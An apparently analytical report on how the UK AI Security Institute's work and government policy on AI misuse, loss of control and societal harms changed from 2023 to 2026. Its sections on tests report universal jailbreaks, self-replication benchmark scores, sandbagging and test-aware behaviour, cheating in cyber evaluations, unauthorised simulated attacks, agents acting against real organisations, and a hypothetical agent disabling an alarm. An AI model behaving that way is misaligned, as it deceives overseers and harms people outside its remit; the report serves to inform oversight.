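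Bias fitted the 2024 rule better than the 2025 one. Under the 2024 rule, a risk had to be significant and plausible, and a well-documented harm is plausible by definition. The 2025 rule is based on how bad the harm could become, which favours risks with weaker evidence and worse possible outcomes, such as loss of control, over bias.

The 2025 agenda also has no entry for privacy or systemic discrimination, both of which the founding paper listed. Its closest item to privacy is a study of whether AI systems can manipulate people into giving away personal information.

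Some research on bias could still take place under other headings. For example, a diagnostic tool that works less well for women could be studied as a case of unreliable output that endangers health. The July follow-up also included research into which groups are most at risk and what makes them vulnerable. The human influence team planned to return to career advice, but to study whether it improves or harms users' wellbeing. The agenda does not mention comparing the advice that richer and poorer people receive.

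### What the Institute left out of its plans

The 2025 agenda covers only part of the Institute's research. AISI named dual-use science as one of its six domains but withheld all details, and it wrote that its research was too sensitive for it to publish its full methods and objectives. The agenda also lists only a sample of future projects.

The published agenda probably understates misuse, because research on chemical and biological weapons is among the most sensitive work the Institute does. Alignment work, much of it mathematical, is safer to discuss in public and takes up a lot of the agenda. Three of the ten programmes concern loss of control, but the share of staff working on it may have been different. None of the three plans breaks down staff or money by risk.

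The agenda was also partly meant to attract researchers, encourage funding and find collaborators. This gave the Institute more reason to describe problems that outsiders could help solve than work that only people with security clearance could do.

With those limits, all three categories pass the naming test in the 2025 agenda, and the Institute planned work on each, though the selection of subjects under societal harms differs from the one in 2023. The agenda contains little that counts towards the test on measures. The Institute hoped to have an effect by informing governments, turning its findings into standards and good practice, and helping companies make their models safer, but it had no power to require any of this.

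### No replacement by late 2026

The May 2025 agenda was "a snapshot in time", and the AI Security Institute expected its list of risks to change. In late November 2026, however, the Institute's list of posts still contained no later general agenda. Its August 2026 job notice for researchers working on future AI agents, *Expression of Interest*, also refers to a "current research agenda". The notice invites people whose ideas do not fit any existing workstream, so the Institute was aware of gaps.

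AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development*, published in October 2026, is the nearest thing to an update of the research agenda. It sets out the practices the Institute thought AI developers most urgently needed, because some risks were now appearing while companies were still developing their systems. It addresses what companies should do and does not replace the agenda.

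The Institute's teams have changed more than its research agenda. AISI's 2026 *Expression of Interest* notice for a Cyber and Autonomous Systems Team shows that the Institute has combined two of the 2025 domains. This makes sense because an AI system that can break into computer networks could help a criminal or act without permission. But combining the domains makes it harder to tell how much of the team's work concerns misuse and how much concerns loss of control.

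By June 2026, the Institute was using "societal impacts" again, this time as the name of a team, after changing the label to "societal resilience" on its website. AISI's *Research Engineer* advert lists the team's subjects as crime, trust in information, psychological wellbeing and malicious social engineering, which means tricking people into giving away information or access. Crime had been under misuse in the 2025 agenda. The advert doesn't mention bias or jobs, but its list is only a set of examples.

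"Loss of control" had also returned to the Institute's description of its own staff. In July 2026, AISI's *Expression of Interest* notice for its Red Team described separate groups for alignment, misuse and control, and said the alignment group's work "centres on loss of control risks".

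## What the Institute tested, published and funded

The Institute's test results, studies and grants are better evidence of its work than its plans are. It began publishing results in 2024, well before it was renamed.

### The first published tests

In his February progress report, *AI Safety Institute*, Hogarth (2024) introduced two new research directors. Geoffrey Irving had led a Google DeepMind team working on the safety of artificial general intelligence. Chris Summerfield would lead the work on societal impacts, which put a senior researcher in charge of that category before the Institute released its first set of model tests.

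The results came out in May 2024. AISI (2024) tested large language models that were already in public use, identifying them only by colours, in four areas:

- Chemistry and biology: on more than 600 questions, most of the five models did about as well as human experts, who could search the web and spend up to an hour on each question.
- Cyber security: the models tried puzzles in which the solver has to find a hidden piece of text, for example by taking a file apart. The best solved more than half of those written for high-school students but struggled with university-level ones.
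- Agents: two models completed 20–40% of the tasks that would take an expert less than an hour. No model completed a task that would take more than four hours.
- Safeguards: researchers used simple attacks on four models, and all four complied with almost every harmful request at least once in five attempts.

The first two areas and the last one concern misuse. The Institute said it tested agents because of both misuse and the possibility of models doing things that people had not intended, so those tests also relate to loss of control. None of the tests measured a societal harm, although the Institute said it was researching how AI directly affects users.

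Computer Weekly's *UK AI Safety Institute to open San Francisco branch* reported that the Institute would not name the models it had tested. The Ada Lovelace Institute questioned how much such evaluations, and voluntary testing in general, could achieve.

Hogarth partly agreed that testing models was not enough. In AISI's *Fourth progress report*, also from May 2024, he wrote that many risks would come from how people deploy a model, and he announced a programme to increase "societal resilience". The Institute was using this phrase under a Conservative government, nine months before the renaming. Its later change from "societal impacts" to "societal resilience" on its website is therefore weaker evidence of a change of direction than it first appears.

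### Biology, chemistry and cyberattacks

In December 2025, ten months after it was renamed, the Institute published its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which summarised two years of tests on more than 30 AI systems. Ministers wanted the report to build public trust and inform policy, according to the UK government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet*. The report has about seventeen pages on misuse, including safeguards, eight on societal impacts and five on loss of control. The loss of control section is titled "Loss of control risks", although the Institute had put the subject under "autonomous systems" in its research plans since February 2024.

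In biology, experts with PhDs scored 38% on a set of difficult open-ended questions. The best models scored up to 60% higher in relative terms, or about 61%. Models first outscored the experts in early 2024.

The more important change was that the Institute now had evidence that AI models could give people practical help. In one study, people without a scientific background tried to write laboratory instructions for recovering a virus. Those who used a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a workable set compared with those who had only the internet. Odds differ from probabilities, so if one in five people succeeded with the internet alone, slightly more than half would have succeeded with AI.

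AISI also reported that novices with access to a model could succeed at hard tasks in a real laboratory, and that those who used it more were more likely to succeed. The second finding is harder to interpret, because the most determined people may have both used the model more and worked harder. Models still had trouble designing a plasmid (a ring of DNA used in genetic engineering) from start to finish.

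Safeguards had improved, but unevenly. The Institute's experts found a "universal jailbreak", an attack that works for many harmful requests, in every system they tested. Finding one for biological requests took ten minutes with one model and more than seven hours with another released six months later. Safeguards against most other kinds of harmful request were much weaker, and basic attacks still worked on some recent models.

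In cyber security, the best models of late 2023 completed fewer than 9% of apprentice-level tasks, which suit someone with less than a year's experience. By the third quarter of 2025, the best models completed half. That year, a model completed an expert-level task for the first time, which normally takes more than ten years' experience. Models did much worse on cyber ranges, which are computer networks built to imitate a real target that an attacker has to get through in many successive stages.

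The Institute also tracks the length of the cyber tasks that models can complete alone, measured by how long a human expert would need. The Trends Report put the doubling time for this length at roughly eight months. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May 2026, gave the Institute's February estimate of 4.7 months since late 2024. The length would grow almost threefold in a year at the older rate and almost sixfold at the newer one. Two models released since February, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, had substantially exceeded both trends, and the Institute did not know whether a still faster trend had begun.

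The estimate of 4.7 months is based on models succeeding 80% of the time with no more than 2.5 million tokens, the units of text they read and write, according to conditions quoted in Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. The token limit matters because models do better with more computing power. *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compared seven models on two ranges, a 32-step attack on a company network and a 7-step attack on an industrial control system, and found no point at which extra computing power stopped helping. By early May 2026, two models had completed one of the Institute's simulated attacks from start to finish, according to AISI's blog, so the Trends Report's finding on ranges was out of date within five months.

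Open-weight models, which anyone can download and strip of their safeguards, were catching up with closed ones. In July 2026 the AI Security Institute estimated that the best open-weight models were four to seven months behind the leading closed models on cyber tasks. The gap was six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025.

### Self-copying and hidden abilities

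To copy itself across the internet, an AI system would have to obtain its own weights and computing power, install itself on the new hardware and keep running. The Institute built RepliBench, a set of 20 tests that simulate parts of this process. On 11 of them, the best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, but by summer 2025 two models succeeded more than 60% of the time.

This is a large increase, but it does not mean a model could copy itself in six attempts out of ten. The top scores AISI reported for each stage were 80% for obtaining weights, 84% for obtaining computing power, 46% for installing a copy and 70% for keeping it running. If the stages were independent, a model with all four scores would complete the sequence about one time in five. The tests are also simpler than the real actions, and a real system would have to avoid detection throughout.

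RepliBench tests only models' ability to copy themselves. In December 2025 the Institute had no evidence that any model had spontaneously tried to do so, or had spontaneously "sandbagged" (deliberately done badly on a test to hide what it can do). Models could sandbag when told to.

The Institute searched for spontaneous sandbagging by using an automated monitor to check more than 2,700 records of its own tests. No model reasoned openly about underperforming, but in a few records the model noticed that it was being tested and acted differently. The Institute acknowledged that the search could have missed a model that deliberately underperformed without saying so in its written reasoning.

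The Institute called catastrophic loss of control uncertain but wrote that its severity "means it warrants close attention". Kanishka Narayan's written answer to Parliament that month closely matches this statement.

In 2026 the Institute published more about what models do without being told to. Its blog lists studies of whether models would sabotage safety research and why they sometimes act against users' intentions. In July, the Institute reported finding cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. In September, it found that GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. By then, agents in one of the Institute's cyber tests had acted against real people and organisations. The Institute had examined in May how oversight of AI systems might weaken. In December, its report *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* found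 that frontier models were becoming harder to oversee.

None of this is self-copying, so it does not contradict the 2025 finding. But it does show that the finding cannot be used to predict how newer models behave when nobody has asked them to misbehave.

### Elections and companionship

The societal chapter of the Trends Report covers politics, emotional dependence and critical infrastructure. AISI chose effects closely tied to what models can do and left out "more diffuse economic or environmental effects". This excluded most effects on the labour market, which the Institute had added to its research plans only seven months earlier. The chapter also has no findings on bias.

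For its work on politics, the Institute surveyed nearly 2,500 British voters. Of those who used chatbots, 32% had used one to research election topics in the week before the 2024 general election, equivalent to 13% of eligible voters. In experiments, using AI increased people's belief in accurate information and reduced their belief in misinformation, by almost the same amount as searching the internet. The Institute noted that other researchers had found AI more misleading.

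In a separate survey of 2,028 people, chosen to match the census, a third had used AI for emotional support or companionship in the past year, and 4% did so every day. Researchers also studied an online forum for users of Character.AI, an AI companion service. During one outage, posts rose to more than thirty times the usual hourly rate, and many users described anxiety, poor sleep or other signs of withdrawal. People who post during an outage are probably the most attached users, so the forum cannot show how common such dependence is.

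These are direct measurements of effects on people, which the first published tests lacked. Most concern individuals' beliefs or feelings, but the 2023 category was broader.

### The political persuasion experiments

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) studied how far chatbots can change political opinions. *Science* published the paper that December. Five of the ten authors worked at the Institute, and Summerfield was one of the two senior authors.

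The paper reports three experiments with 76,977 adults in the UK. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, talked to one of 19 models, then rated it again. Researchers instructed the models to persuade participants of a particular position on one of 707 issues. Conversations lasted nine minutes on average. To measure the effect, researchers compared the ratings with those of a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

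The most persuasive unmodified model, a March 2025 version of GPT-4o, moved opinions by almost 12 points. For two of the models, conversations were 41% and 52% more persuasive than a 200-word message from the same model. Between 36% and 42% of the effect remained a month later.

Hackenburg and colleagues then looked for what made some models more persuasive than others:

- Size: ten times as much computing power in training added about 1.6 points.
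- Later training: two versions of GPT-4o of the same size, which differed only in the training they received after the initial phase, were 3.5 points apart.
- Personal details: giving the model information about the participant added less than half a point.
- Facts: telling the model to use facts and evidence raised the effect from 8.3 to 10.6 points, compared with simply asking it to be persuasive.

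Telling the models to use facts made them more persuasive, even though many of their claims were wrong. Overall, 81% of the models' claims were accurate, but for the March version of GPT-4o the figure fell from 78% to 62% when researchers told it to use facts. The researchers estimated that the most persuasive combination of methods would move opinions by about 16 points, and by more than 26 among people who had disagreed at the start. Almost 30% of the claims made with that combination were inaccurate. The false claims do not seem to be what made the models persuasive. When researchers told one model to make things up, it made more false claims but did not change more minds.

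The finding most relevant to misuse involved a small, freely available model. The researchers had it draft at least twelve replies at each turn and used a second model to choose the most persuasive. This raised its effect from about 6 points to 9, about the same as an older version of GPT-4o. A political group with little money could therefore build a persuasive chatbot without getting round any company's safeguards.

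It is uncertain how much this matters outside an experiment. The participants were taking part in a paid survey, and few people choose to spend nine minutes arguing with a chatbot about housing policy. But participants could have stopped after two exchanges without losing their fee, and on average they continued for seven.

AISI's Trends Report simplifies one of the paper's results, stating that persuasiveness rises with model size both for models its own researchers had trained and for commercial ones. In the paper, the link among commercial models was too weak to be reliable, probably because companies train their models so differently.

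The study ran from 4 December 2024 to 12 May 2025, continuing for three months after Peter Kyle renamed the Institute. It is relevant to both misuse and societal harms, which still interested the Institute after the renaming.

### What 177,000 tools reveal about AI agents

With the right tool, an AI agent can buy a share, not just recommend one as a chatbot can. In *How are AI agents used?*, Stein (2026) analysed 177,436 such tools to find out what people were letting agents do. Stein works at the Institute and at Oxford, and the project was part of the Institute's collaboration with the Bank of England.

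The tools follow the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting AI agents to other software. Developers publish many of them openly, so Stein could collect those created between November 2024 and February 2026 and use a language model to help classify them. Perception tools read information, for example by searching for concert tickets, and reasoning tools analyse it. Action tools change something outside the agent, for example by editing a file or sending cryptocurrency.

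Over the sixteen months, action tools rose from 27% to 65% of use. AISI's *How are AI Agents used?*, a summary for general readers, gives the starting figure as 24%. Much of the growth came from tools that let an agent operate a browser or a whole computer, where it can do far more than its user may have intended. By AISI's count, action tools made up 95% of downloads of general-purpose tools.

Most agents were doing office and programming work. Software and IT accounted for 67% of the tools and 90% of downloads. Stein judged how serious a mistake could be using an American database that rates the consequences of decisions in different occupations. Most action tools supported medium-stakes work, but finance was an exception. The number of servers (the small programs that make tools available) that could make payments rose from 46 in January 2025 to more than 1,200 a year later. Many of these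 dealt in cryptocurrency, where a mistaken payment may be impossible to reverse.

AI was also helping to build the tools. The share of new servers with signs of AI assistance rose from 6% in January 2025 to 62% in February 2026, so the number of tools may soon depend less on how many programmers are available.

These figures are seriously limited because Stein measured use by downloads, and a company may download a tool and never run it, or run it thousands of times a day. Download figures were available for 42,498 of the tools, and the data exclude companies' private tools. About half the downloads came from the United States, partly because the main source of location data has mostly Western users.

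The Institute lists Stein's study under societal resilience, but it measures exposure to harm rather than harm itself. Stein describes large-scale risks, such as many financial agents withdrawing money at once and causing a bank run, as mostly theoretical. The study's data could give early warning of misuse or of errors by misaligned agents. It could also give some indication of which jobs agents are starting to do. None of the Institute's main published studies comes closer than this to covering labour market disruption. In February 2026, the Institute published a pilot study with the government's new Future of Work Unit, but the pilot measured how much AI raised workers' productivity, not whether anyone lost a job.

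### Grants

The Institute also pays outside researchers, and its three main grant programmes have different purposes.

The first programme funds work on "systemic AI safety", or ways to protect society as AI spreads. It appears to be the resilience programme that ministers promised in May 2024. Applications opened that October, with up to £200,000 available per project. In April 2025, after the Institute had changed its name, it announced 20 awards under the title *Strengthening AI resilience*. At the maximum grant, these would cost £4 million.

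The Challenge Fund opened in March 2025, weeks after the renaming. According to techUK, it supports research on how to test whether AI systems can resist misuse and remain under human oversight. It therefore covers both misuse and loss of control.

The Alignment Project is the largest of the programmes with known sums. In February 2026, AISI announced 60 projects and total funding of £27 million for research into making AI systems behave as people intend. Partners contributed to the total and may have provided a good part of it, since AISI puts the grant money it can mobilise at more than £15 million. The total is almost seven times the most that the 20 systemic safety awards could have cost. Based on these two programmes, the largest increase in grant money after the renaming went to research on loss of control, the category that some journalists thought the Institute had abandoned.

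### Counting the Institute's posts

AISI's blog gives a rough picture of how its published work changed. In late November 2026 it listed 97 posts, the latest from 26 October. The table sorts them by the main subject of their title and summary. Posts on cyber security, chemistry and biology, crime or safeguards count as misuse. Posts on control, alignment, the automation of AI development or agents acting without permission count as loss of control. Posts on persuasion and other effects on users count as societal. The last row covers general tools, partnerships and posts on several subjects.

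| Main subject | Before 14 February 2025 | After |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse | 3 | 20 |
| Loss of control | 2 | 18 |
| Societal harms | 2 | 8 |
| Several subjects or none | 18 | 26 |
| Total | 25 | 72 |

The share of societal posts rose slightly, from 8% to 11%, while posts on misuse and loss of control grew much faster. The early numbers are so small that one more post would change the shares noticeably. No title or summary mentions bias in either period, although a 2024 post on evaluations describes the experiment in which a model gave richer and poorer teenagers different career advice. The Institute had therefore published very little on bias before Kyle ruled out a focus on it.

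Cyber security is relevant to both misuse and loss of control, so the balance between them depends on where its posts are counted. Nine of the 20 later misuse posts are about cyber security, and counting them under loss of control instead would give 11 posts on misuse and 27 on loss of control.

The blog is also incomplete, because the Institute published some of its sandbagging research on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety researchers. Counting posts also gives a post about a partnership the same weight as a study that took two years.

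Secrecy distorts the published record more. The Institute's blog has no post mainly about chemistry or biology between late 2024 and October 2026, but the Trends Report contains biological and chemical test results from throughout 2025. The Institute also withheld the details of its most dangerous tests, did not name the models, and often shares findings directly with the companies. Like the 2025 research agenda, the published results therefore probably understate its work on misuse.

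## Laws, departments and money behind each category

The Institute can study a risk but cannot make companies act on it. Compelling them would take an act of Parliament, which Labour promised before the 2024 election. By the start of December 2026, Labour had not passed that act, although it had legislated on sexual images, moved the Institute to the centre of government and allocated hundreds of millions of pounds to biological and cyber defences.

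### The promised law on the most powerful models

Labour's 2024 manifesto made two promises about AI safety: binding regulation for the few companies that build the most powerful models, and a ban on creating sexually explicit deepfakes (realistic fake images of real people). Parliament has since passed the ban but not the regulation.

In the King's Speech of July 2024, which set out the new government's planned laws, ministers listed no AI bill and said only that they would seek to establish appropriate legislation on powerful models. Peter Kyle made a firmer commitment that November, saying he would put the companies' voluntary testing agreements into law the following year and turn the Institute into an arm's-length body.

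A testing law would have stopped companies from refusing to show the Institute new models. Putting the Institute on a statutory footing would have meant that Parliament defined its job, so a minister could not have dropped a subject such as bias just by issuing a press release. Neither change was tied to one category of risk, but work on misuse and loss of control stood to benefit most because the Institute's model tests mainly covered those risks.

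The bill did not appear in 2025. Kyle was still promising compulsory testing when he renamed the Institute that February. By June ministers were planning a larger bill that would also deal with AI companies' use of copyrighted work, which delayed the law by at least a year. A month later the government told the House of Lords that it still intended to legislate.

Andy Burnham's government has been no more specific. Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, promised to "legislate wherever necessary" in an October 2026 speech, *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (Narayan, 2026). Days earlier, *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) had described a government struggling to agree on how far its rules should go and which risks they should address. The only bill in the 30 November announcement, *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office,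 2026), is on cyber security. In the same announcement, Burnham offered other countries the Institute's expertise but did not mention giving the Institute a statutory footing.

More than 70 MPs and peers wanted to go much further and asked Burnham to support a ban on superintelligence proposed by Alex Sobel, a Labour MP (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*). The government replied that a ban was not the right approach. A sizeable group in Parliament was therefore concerned about loss of control by September 2026, two months before Burnham made it a theme of his own.

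Without a law, the Institute's access to new models depends on goodwill. In *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, a written statement of 12 October, Narayan (2026) told MPs that ministers had spent several weeks working with AI companies and the American government "to retain access" to the most powerful models before their release. The talks included a gathering hosted by the King at Dumfries House in Scotland and meetings at the United Nations in New York. They succeeded, and the Institute was testing models including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. But ministers had to work to keep this access, so they could lose it. A British law would have given them something to fall back on if talks failed, though they would still have needed diplomacy because most of the companies are American.

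Narayan also told companies that they should not release a system if they could not adequately control its risks. Sixteen of them had promised much the same at Seoul in 2024, but two and a half years later the government was still requesting this rather than requiring it.

### Risk in the AI Opportunities Action Plan

Labour's detailed plan for AI, the AI Opportunities Action Plan, was mostly about growth. It came out in January 2025, a month before the renaming. Matt Clifford, a technology investor who had helped Rishi Sunak's government organise the Bletchley summit, wrote it. Most of his 50 recommendations concern computing power, data, skills and ways to get businesses and public services to use AI.

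Clifford treated safety mainly as a condition for that growth, and grouped it with regulation. He recommended that the government continue to support and expand the Institute, including its research on societal resilience, and help develop a market for checks on AI systems. In his February letter on the renaming, Kyle cited the plan as a sign of the government's optimism, then added that Britain could not seize the opportunity "unless we mitigate its potential risks".

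The plan is therefore weak evidence that the government had lost interest in risk, and it gives no reason for narrowing the Institute's work to security. It offered the Institute continued support, which counts as work on all the risks the Institute studied. But it proposed no binding rules for developers on any of those risks, so it did not make up for the missing bill.

### What happened to bias

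When Kyle took work on bias away from the Institute, he named two alternatives: the Fairness Innovation Challenge and his department's work on AI assurance. Both already existed, and neither was a substitute for the work the Institute had begun.

Sunak's government opened the Fairness Innovation Challenge, a small grant competition, in October 2023. It offered up to £400,000 for projects to reduce bias and discrimination in AI. The government announced four winners the following May, one each in recruitment, healthcare, finance and higher education. Kyle cited the competition nine months after that. Its budget was about 1.5% of the £27 million that the Institute and its partners later put into the Alignment Project.

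AI assurance is a broad term for the audits, tests and certificates that organisations use to show that their AI systems work as they should. The government mostly publishes guidance and encourages private firms to offer these services. For example, an employer might pay an assurance firm to check whether a recruitment tool rejects too many older applicants. That could protect people from a biased product, but only if someone chooses to pay for the check, and the result may never become public.

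The Institute's career-advice experiment, by contrast, tested a general-purpose model directly. A public body could have repeated the test on each new generation of models and published the trend, but none seems to have taken on this work for frontier models. Narayan's statements to Parliament in September and October 2026 do not mention bias, and the Cabinet Office did not assign responsibility for bias to any department when it announced the reorganisation of July 2026. The same reorganisation moved the Office for Equality and Opportunity to the housing ministry, separate from the people who test AI models.

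People harmed by bias still have some legal protection. The Equality Act 2010 applies to employers that discriminate, whether or not they use software to do it. But a job applicant has to suspect discrimination before making a claim, and research on the models would help uncover cases that nobody suspects.

### Sexual images and children's social media

Ministers have been more active on harms that voters can easily see. In his October speech, Narayan said the government's responsibility "begins with protecting people from new social harms". He was proud of having banned the use of AI to make intimate images of women and girls without their consent, and announced a ban on social media for under-16s. He also recalled standing up to "the richest man in the world", apparently a reference to Elon Musk, whose chatbot Grok had produced sexualised images of real women at users' request.

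The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 made it an offence to create an intimate image of an adult without consent, or to ask someone else to create one. Earlier law had focused on people who shared such images.

But Narayan's label does not match the 2023 categories. A man who uses an app to undress a colleague in a photograph does so on purpose, so the offence is a measure against misuse. The plan announced in February 2025 to outlaw AI tools made to produce images of child sexual abuse is also a measure against misuse. The victims are private individuals, not the state, which may be why ministers describe the harm as social.

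The social media ban comes closer to the 2023 category of societal harms, because it concerns the effects of a product that works as designed. But it would restrict children's access to platforms, and is only partly about AI. It was still a proposal in July 2026, when Ball wrote that the culture department would have to take it through Parliament.

Together, these measures cover few of the societal harms listed in the discussion paper. They do not deal with bias, job losses or false information spread by accident.

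### The break-up of the science and technology department

Until July 2026, one department was responsible for nearly all of this. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology housed the Institute, the teams working on online safety and disinformation, and Britain's science policy. Burnham closed it in his first week and divided its work between three others:

- The Cabinet Office took over AI strategy, the use of AI in public services and the Institute.
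- The culture department took over digital policy, including online safety and disinformation. It also became solely responsible for overseeing Ofcom, the regulator that enforces the Online Safety Act.
- The business department took over science and innovation, and helps companies to adopt AI.

The Institute is now much closer to the prime minister. It sits alongside bodies including an AI Taskforce, which reports directly to Burnham. Lord Vallance, a former government chief scientific adviser, chairs the Taskforce. In November Burnham also created a cabinet committee on AI and said he would chair it, according to the Prime Minister's Office.

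The Cabinet Office gave growth and better public services as its main reasons for the changes. It wanted the taskforce to "unlock the opportunities" of AI, and did not cite any risk as a reason for moving the Institute. The move raised the Institute's standing, but it is weak evidence that Burnham was already worried about loss of control in July.

Some specialists expected the reorganisation to cause confusion. Tom Loosemore, who helped found the Government Digital Service, pointed out that the culture department had gained a government team that builds AI tools, and the business department a role in frontier technologies. Ball, who reported his comments, thought it unclear how much of this the AI minister would oversee day to day. An unnamed consultant told Ball not to expect much work from the affected officials before September or October.

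The new arrangement does not give each risk category its own minister. Narayan, who now attends cabinet, speaks for the government on frontier AI and the Institute, and therefore on loss of control. Responsibility for misuse is shared more widely. Dan Jarvis, the security minister, is responsible for a national cyber security plan due on 9 December, and Liz Lloyd is the cyber minister. Lisa Nandy, the culture secretary, is responsible for online safety and disinformation. No minister is clearly responsible for bias in AI or for AI's effect on jobs.

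A single case can involve most of them. Suppose criminals use an AI system to imitate a company director's voice and trick staff into transferring money. Jarvis would be concerned with the crime, Lloyd with the company's defences, Nandy with any platform that carried the fake recording, and Narayan with the model that produced it.

The clearest separation is between the Institute and online harms. Narayan used to be minister for AI and online safety, but he is now Minister for Artificial Intelligence, and a different department handles online safety. He said in October that he was working "hand in glove" with Nandy, and their departments published joint plans that day. But no single secretary of state can now move staff or money between work on societal harms and work on frontier models.

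### The money

The Institute began with £100 million that Sunak's government had set aside for its predecessor, the Frontier AI Taskforce. It now reports funding of £66 million a year. In the autumn of 2026 the chancellor, John Healey, promised it another £120 million, according to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026). The Treasury did not say how many years this would cover, but it would raise the Institute's annual funding by about 60%, to £106 million, if spread over three years, or by about a third if spread over five.

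Healey made the announcement four days before the Budget on 28 October (HM Treasury, *Budget 2026*, 2026). The government had already committed £115 million from its Defence Investment Plan, which Narayan described to Parliament on 7 September (*Artificial intelligence update*, 2026). The table sorts the main sums by the category each most resembles.

| Programme | Sum | Closest category |
|---|---|---|
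| AI biosecurity and a capability to respond to incidents involving AI agents (Defence Investment Plan) | £115 million | Misuse and loss of control |
| National AI Biosecurity Initiative (Budget) | £165 million | Misuse |
| AI Security Institute (Budget) | £120 million | All three, but mainly misuse and loss of control |
| Centre for finding weaknesses in computer systems (Budget) | £70 million | Misuse |
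| National Cyber Shield (Budget) | £60 million | Misuse |
| Research on AI and jobs (Budget) | £10 million a year | Societal harms |

Misuse receives by far the most money. Biological and cyber defences get £295 million, or 71%, of the £415 million for the four security items in the Budget package. Some of the Institute's £120 million will also pay for tests of weapons knowledge and hacking.

The biosecurity money includes £100 million for a laboratory that will use AI to detect and monitor biological threats. The other £65 million is for disease surveillance and medical countermeasures against priority pathogens. Both would help in a natural epidemic as well as an attack. OpenAI and Anthropic will also give the laboratory up to £200 million in credits to use their models, twice the government's contribution. The laboratory is separate from the Institute, but the government still receives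 a large benefit from two companies whose models it tests and has promised to regulate.

Spending on loss of control is harder to identify. The only money for it outside the Institute is part of the £115 million, which Narayan gave as a single figure for two programmes. One is on biosecurity, which belongs with misuse, and the other will help the government respond when AI agents cause serious harm. Narayan said in October that ministers were taking "first steps" on the second programme and that plans were still in development.

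Ministers may have given a risk little money and still thought it important. Alignment research costs far less than a biological laboratory, and no known equipment prevents loss of control. Cyber defences also help against loss of control, since those that keep a criminal gang out of a hospital network may also keep out a runaway AI agent.

The £10 million a year for jobs will pay for work on how AI will change employment and how Britain should prepare. It gives labour market disruption its own budget, which the Institute's pilot study on productivity did not. The money will not support people who lose their jobs. Keeping Narayan's October promise that working people would never have to bear the cost of the change will take far more money.

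Headline totals make the spending on AI risk look larger than it is. On 30 November the Prime Minister's Office said that the Budget had put "another £500 million" behind testing frontier AI, but the same sum also covers cyber defences and the protection of schools, hospitals and councils. Much of this is ordinary computer security that public bodies would need even if AI stopped improving. If all four security items are part of the £500 million, £85 million remains for other purposes. *Budget 2026*, a report for City AM (Koopman, 2026), gives a total of more than £700 million because it also counts support for British technology firms, including £60 million for a state fund that invests in AI companies.

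The government announced money for AI biosecurity twice in seven weeks, first £115 million and then £165 million. It did not say whether the second sum includes any of the first, so adding them could count some of the money twice.

### Loss of control in a cyber security law

While the frontier AI bill stalled, ministers started using the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill instead. It would tighten the rules for organisations that provide essential services, such as energy, water and healthcare, and extend them to data centres and companies that run other organisations' computer systems. Organisations covered by the bill would have to report serious attacks within 24 hours and could face larger fines for poor security.

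This was originally a measure against misuse, and some later changes kept that purpose. Martin (2026) reported in *UK government seeks powers to secretly block risky tech suppliers* that in August 2026 ministers proposed powers to stop essential services from buying from a risky technology supplier, perhaps without ever naming the supplier in public. The ministers adapted the idea from the rules Britain had used to restrict equipment made by the Chinese company Huawei.

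On 12 October Narayan added loss of control, telling Parliament that the government was considering how the bill's regime could ensure that "AI cyber and loss of control risks are better understood and protected against". His modest examples were finding and reporting near misses, reducing AI risks that run across several organisations, and learning from incidents. *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026), a Cabinet Office press release from the same day, defined loss of control as a risk "where autonomous AI systems evade human oversight", almost the same words ministers had used at Seoul.

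An electricity company might use an AI agent to schedule repairs, and the agent might turn off an alarm that keeps interrupting its work. If an engineer turns the alarm back on before anything goes wrong, the company has not suffered an attack or lost power, so it may have no reason to tell anyone. A duty to report near misses would let a regulator warn other companies that use the same agent.

A week later the government proposed an amendment on AI. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* described its purpose as understanding how AI cyber security incidents happen and preventing more of them. This purpose is narrower than Narayan's proposal. An agent breaking into a computer network on its own would count as a cyber security incident, but an agent gradually taking over decisions inside a hospital without a breach might not.

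In the opinion article *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, Smith (2026) gave a very different account of the new clause. In Smith's reading, it would let ministers inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, require them to test their models and punish those that refused. If an energy company used an AI model, the model's developer could fall under the law as a critical supplier. Smith objected that the government had introduced such a wide power at the last main stage for amendments, leaving about a day for debate. Smith also warned that more regulation could delay British access to foreign models, citing research which found that 7% of model releases already arrived later in Britain than in the United States, or did not arrive at all.

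The two accounts may both be right. Ministers often take a broad power in an act and decide how to use it later, in regulations. According to Telecompaper, regulations and a consultation with industry would follow. If ministers used the power as widely as Smith feared, the clause could replace part of the missing frontier AI bill, including compulsory testing. If they used it only to collect reports of cyber incidents, it would hardly affect developers. Smith's figure for delays supports the objection less than it seems to, because Britain had no law on frontier models when those delays occurred.

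Even on the broader reading, the law would reach developers through their customers. Because it protects essential services, it would cover a model that escaped from a company's own laboratory only if the company also supplied one of those services. The 2025 research agenda had specifically identified AI used inside the companies that develop it as a place where loss of control could begin.

The government was preparing another measure on misuse. In the Budget, it promised to consult in 2027 on who should be liable for cyber breaches, which could make software companies pay for insecure products. Martin (2026), in *UK to look at making software companies liable for cyber breaches*, pointed out that the pledge takes up one bullet point in a 166-page document.

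The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill was close to becoming law by late November. The Commons considered the Lords' amendments on 24 November, according to Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026). Six days later the government promised to pass it with one more amendment, committing ministers to review whether the new rules should also apply to the government's own services.

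## Incidents and official advice on loss of control in 2026

In February 2025 Kyle mentioned the risks that might come "from the models themselves" only near the end of his letter on the Institute's new name. By November 2026 Andy Burnham was telling MPs that every country should rally behind the principle of human control over AI. The biggest change in between came in the summer of 2026, when AI agents under test, including some in the Institute's own experiments, acted against real organisations without permission.

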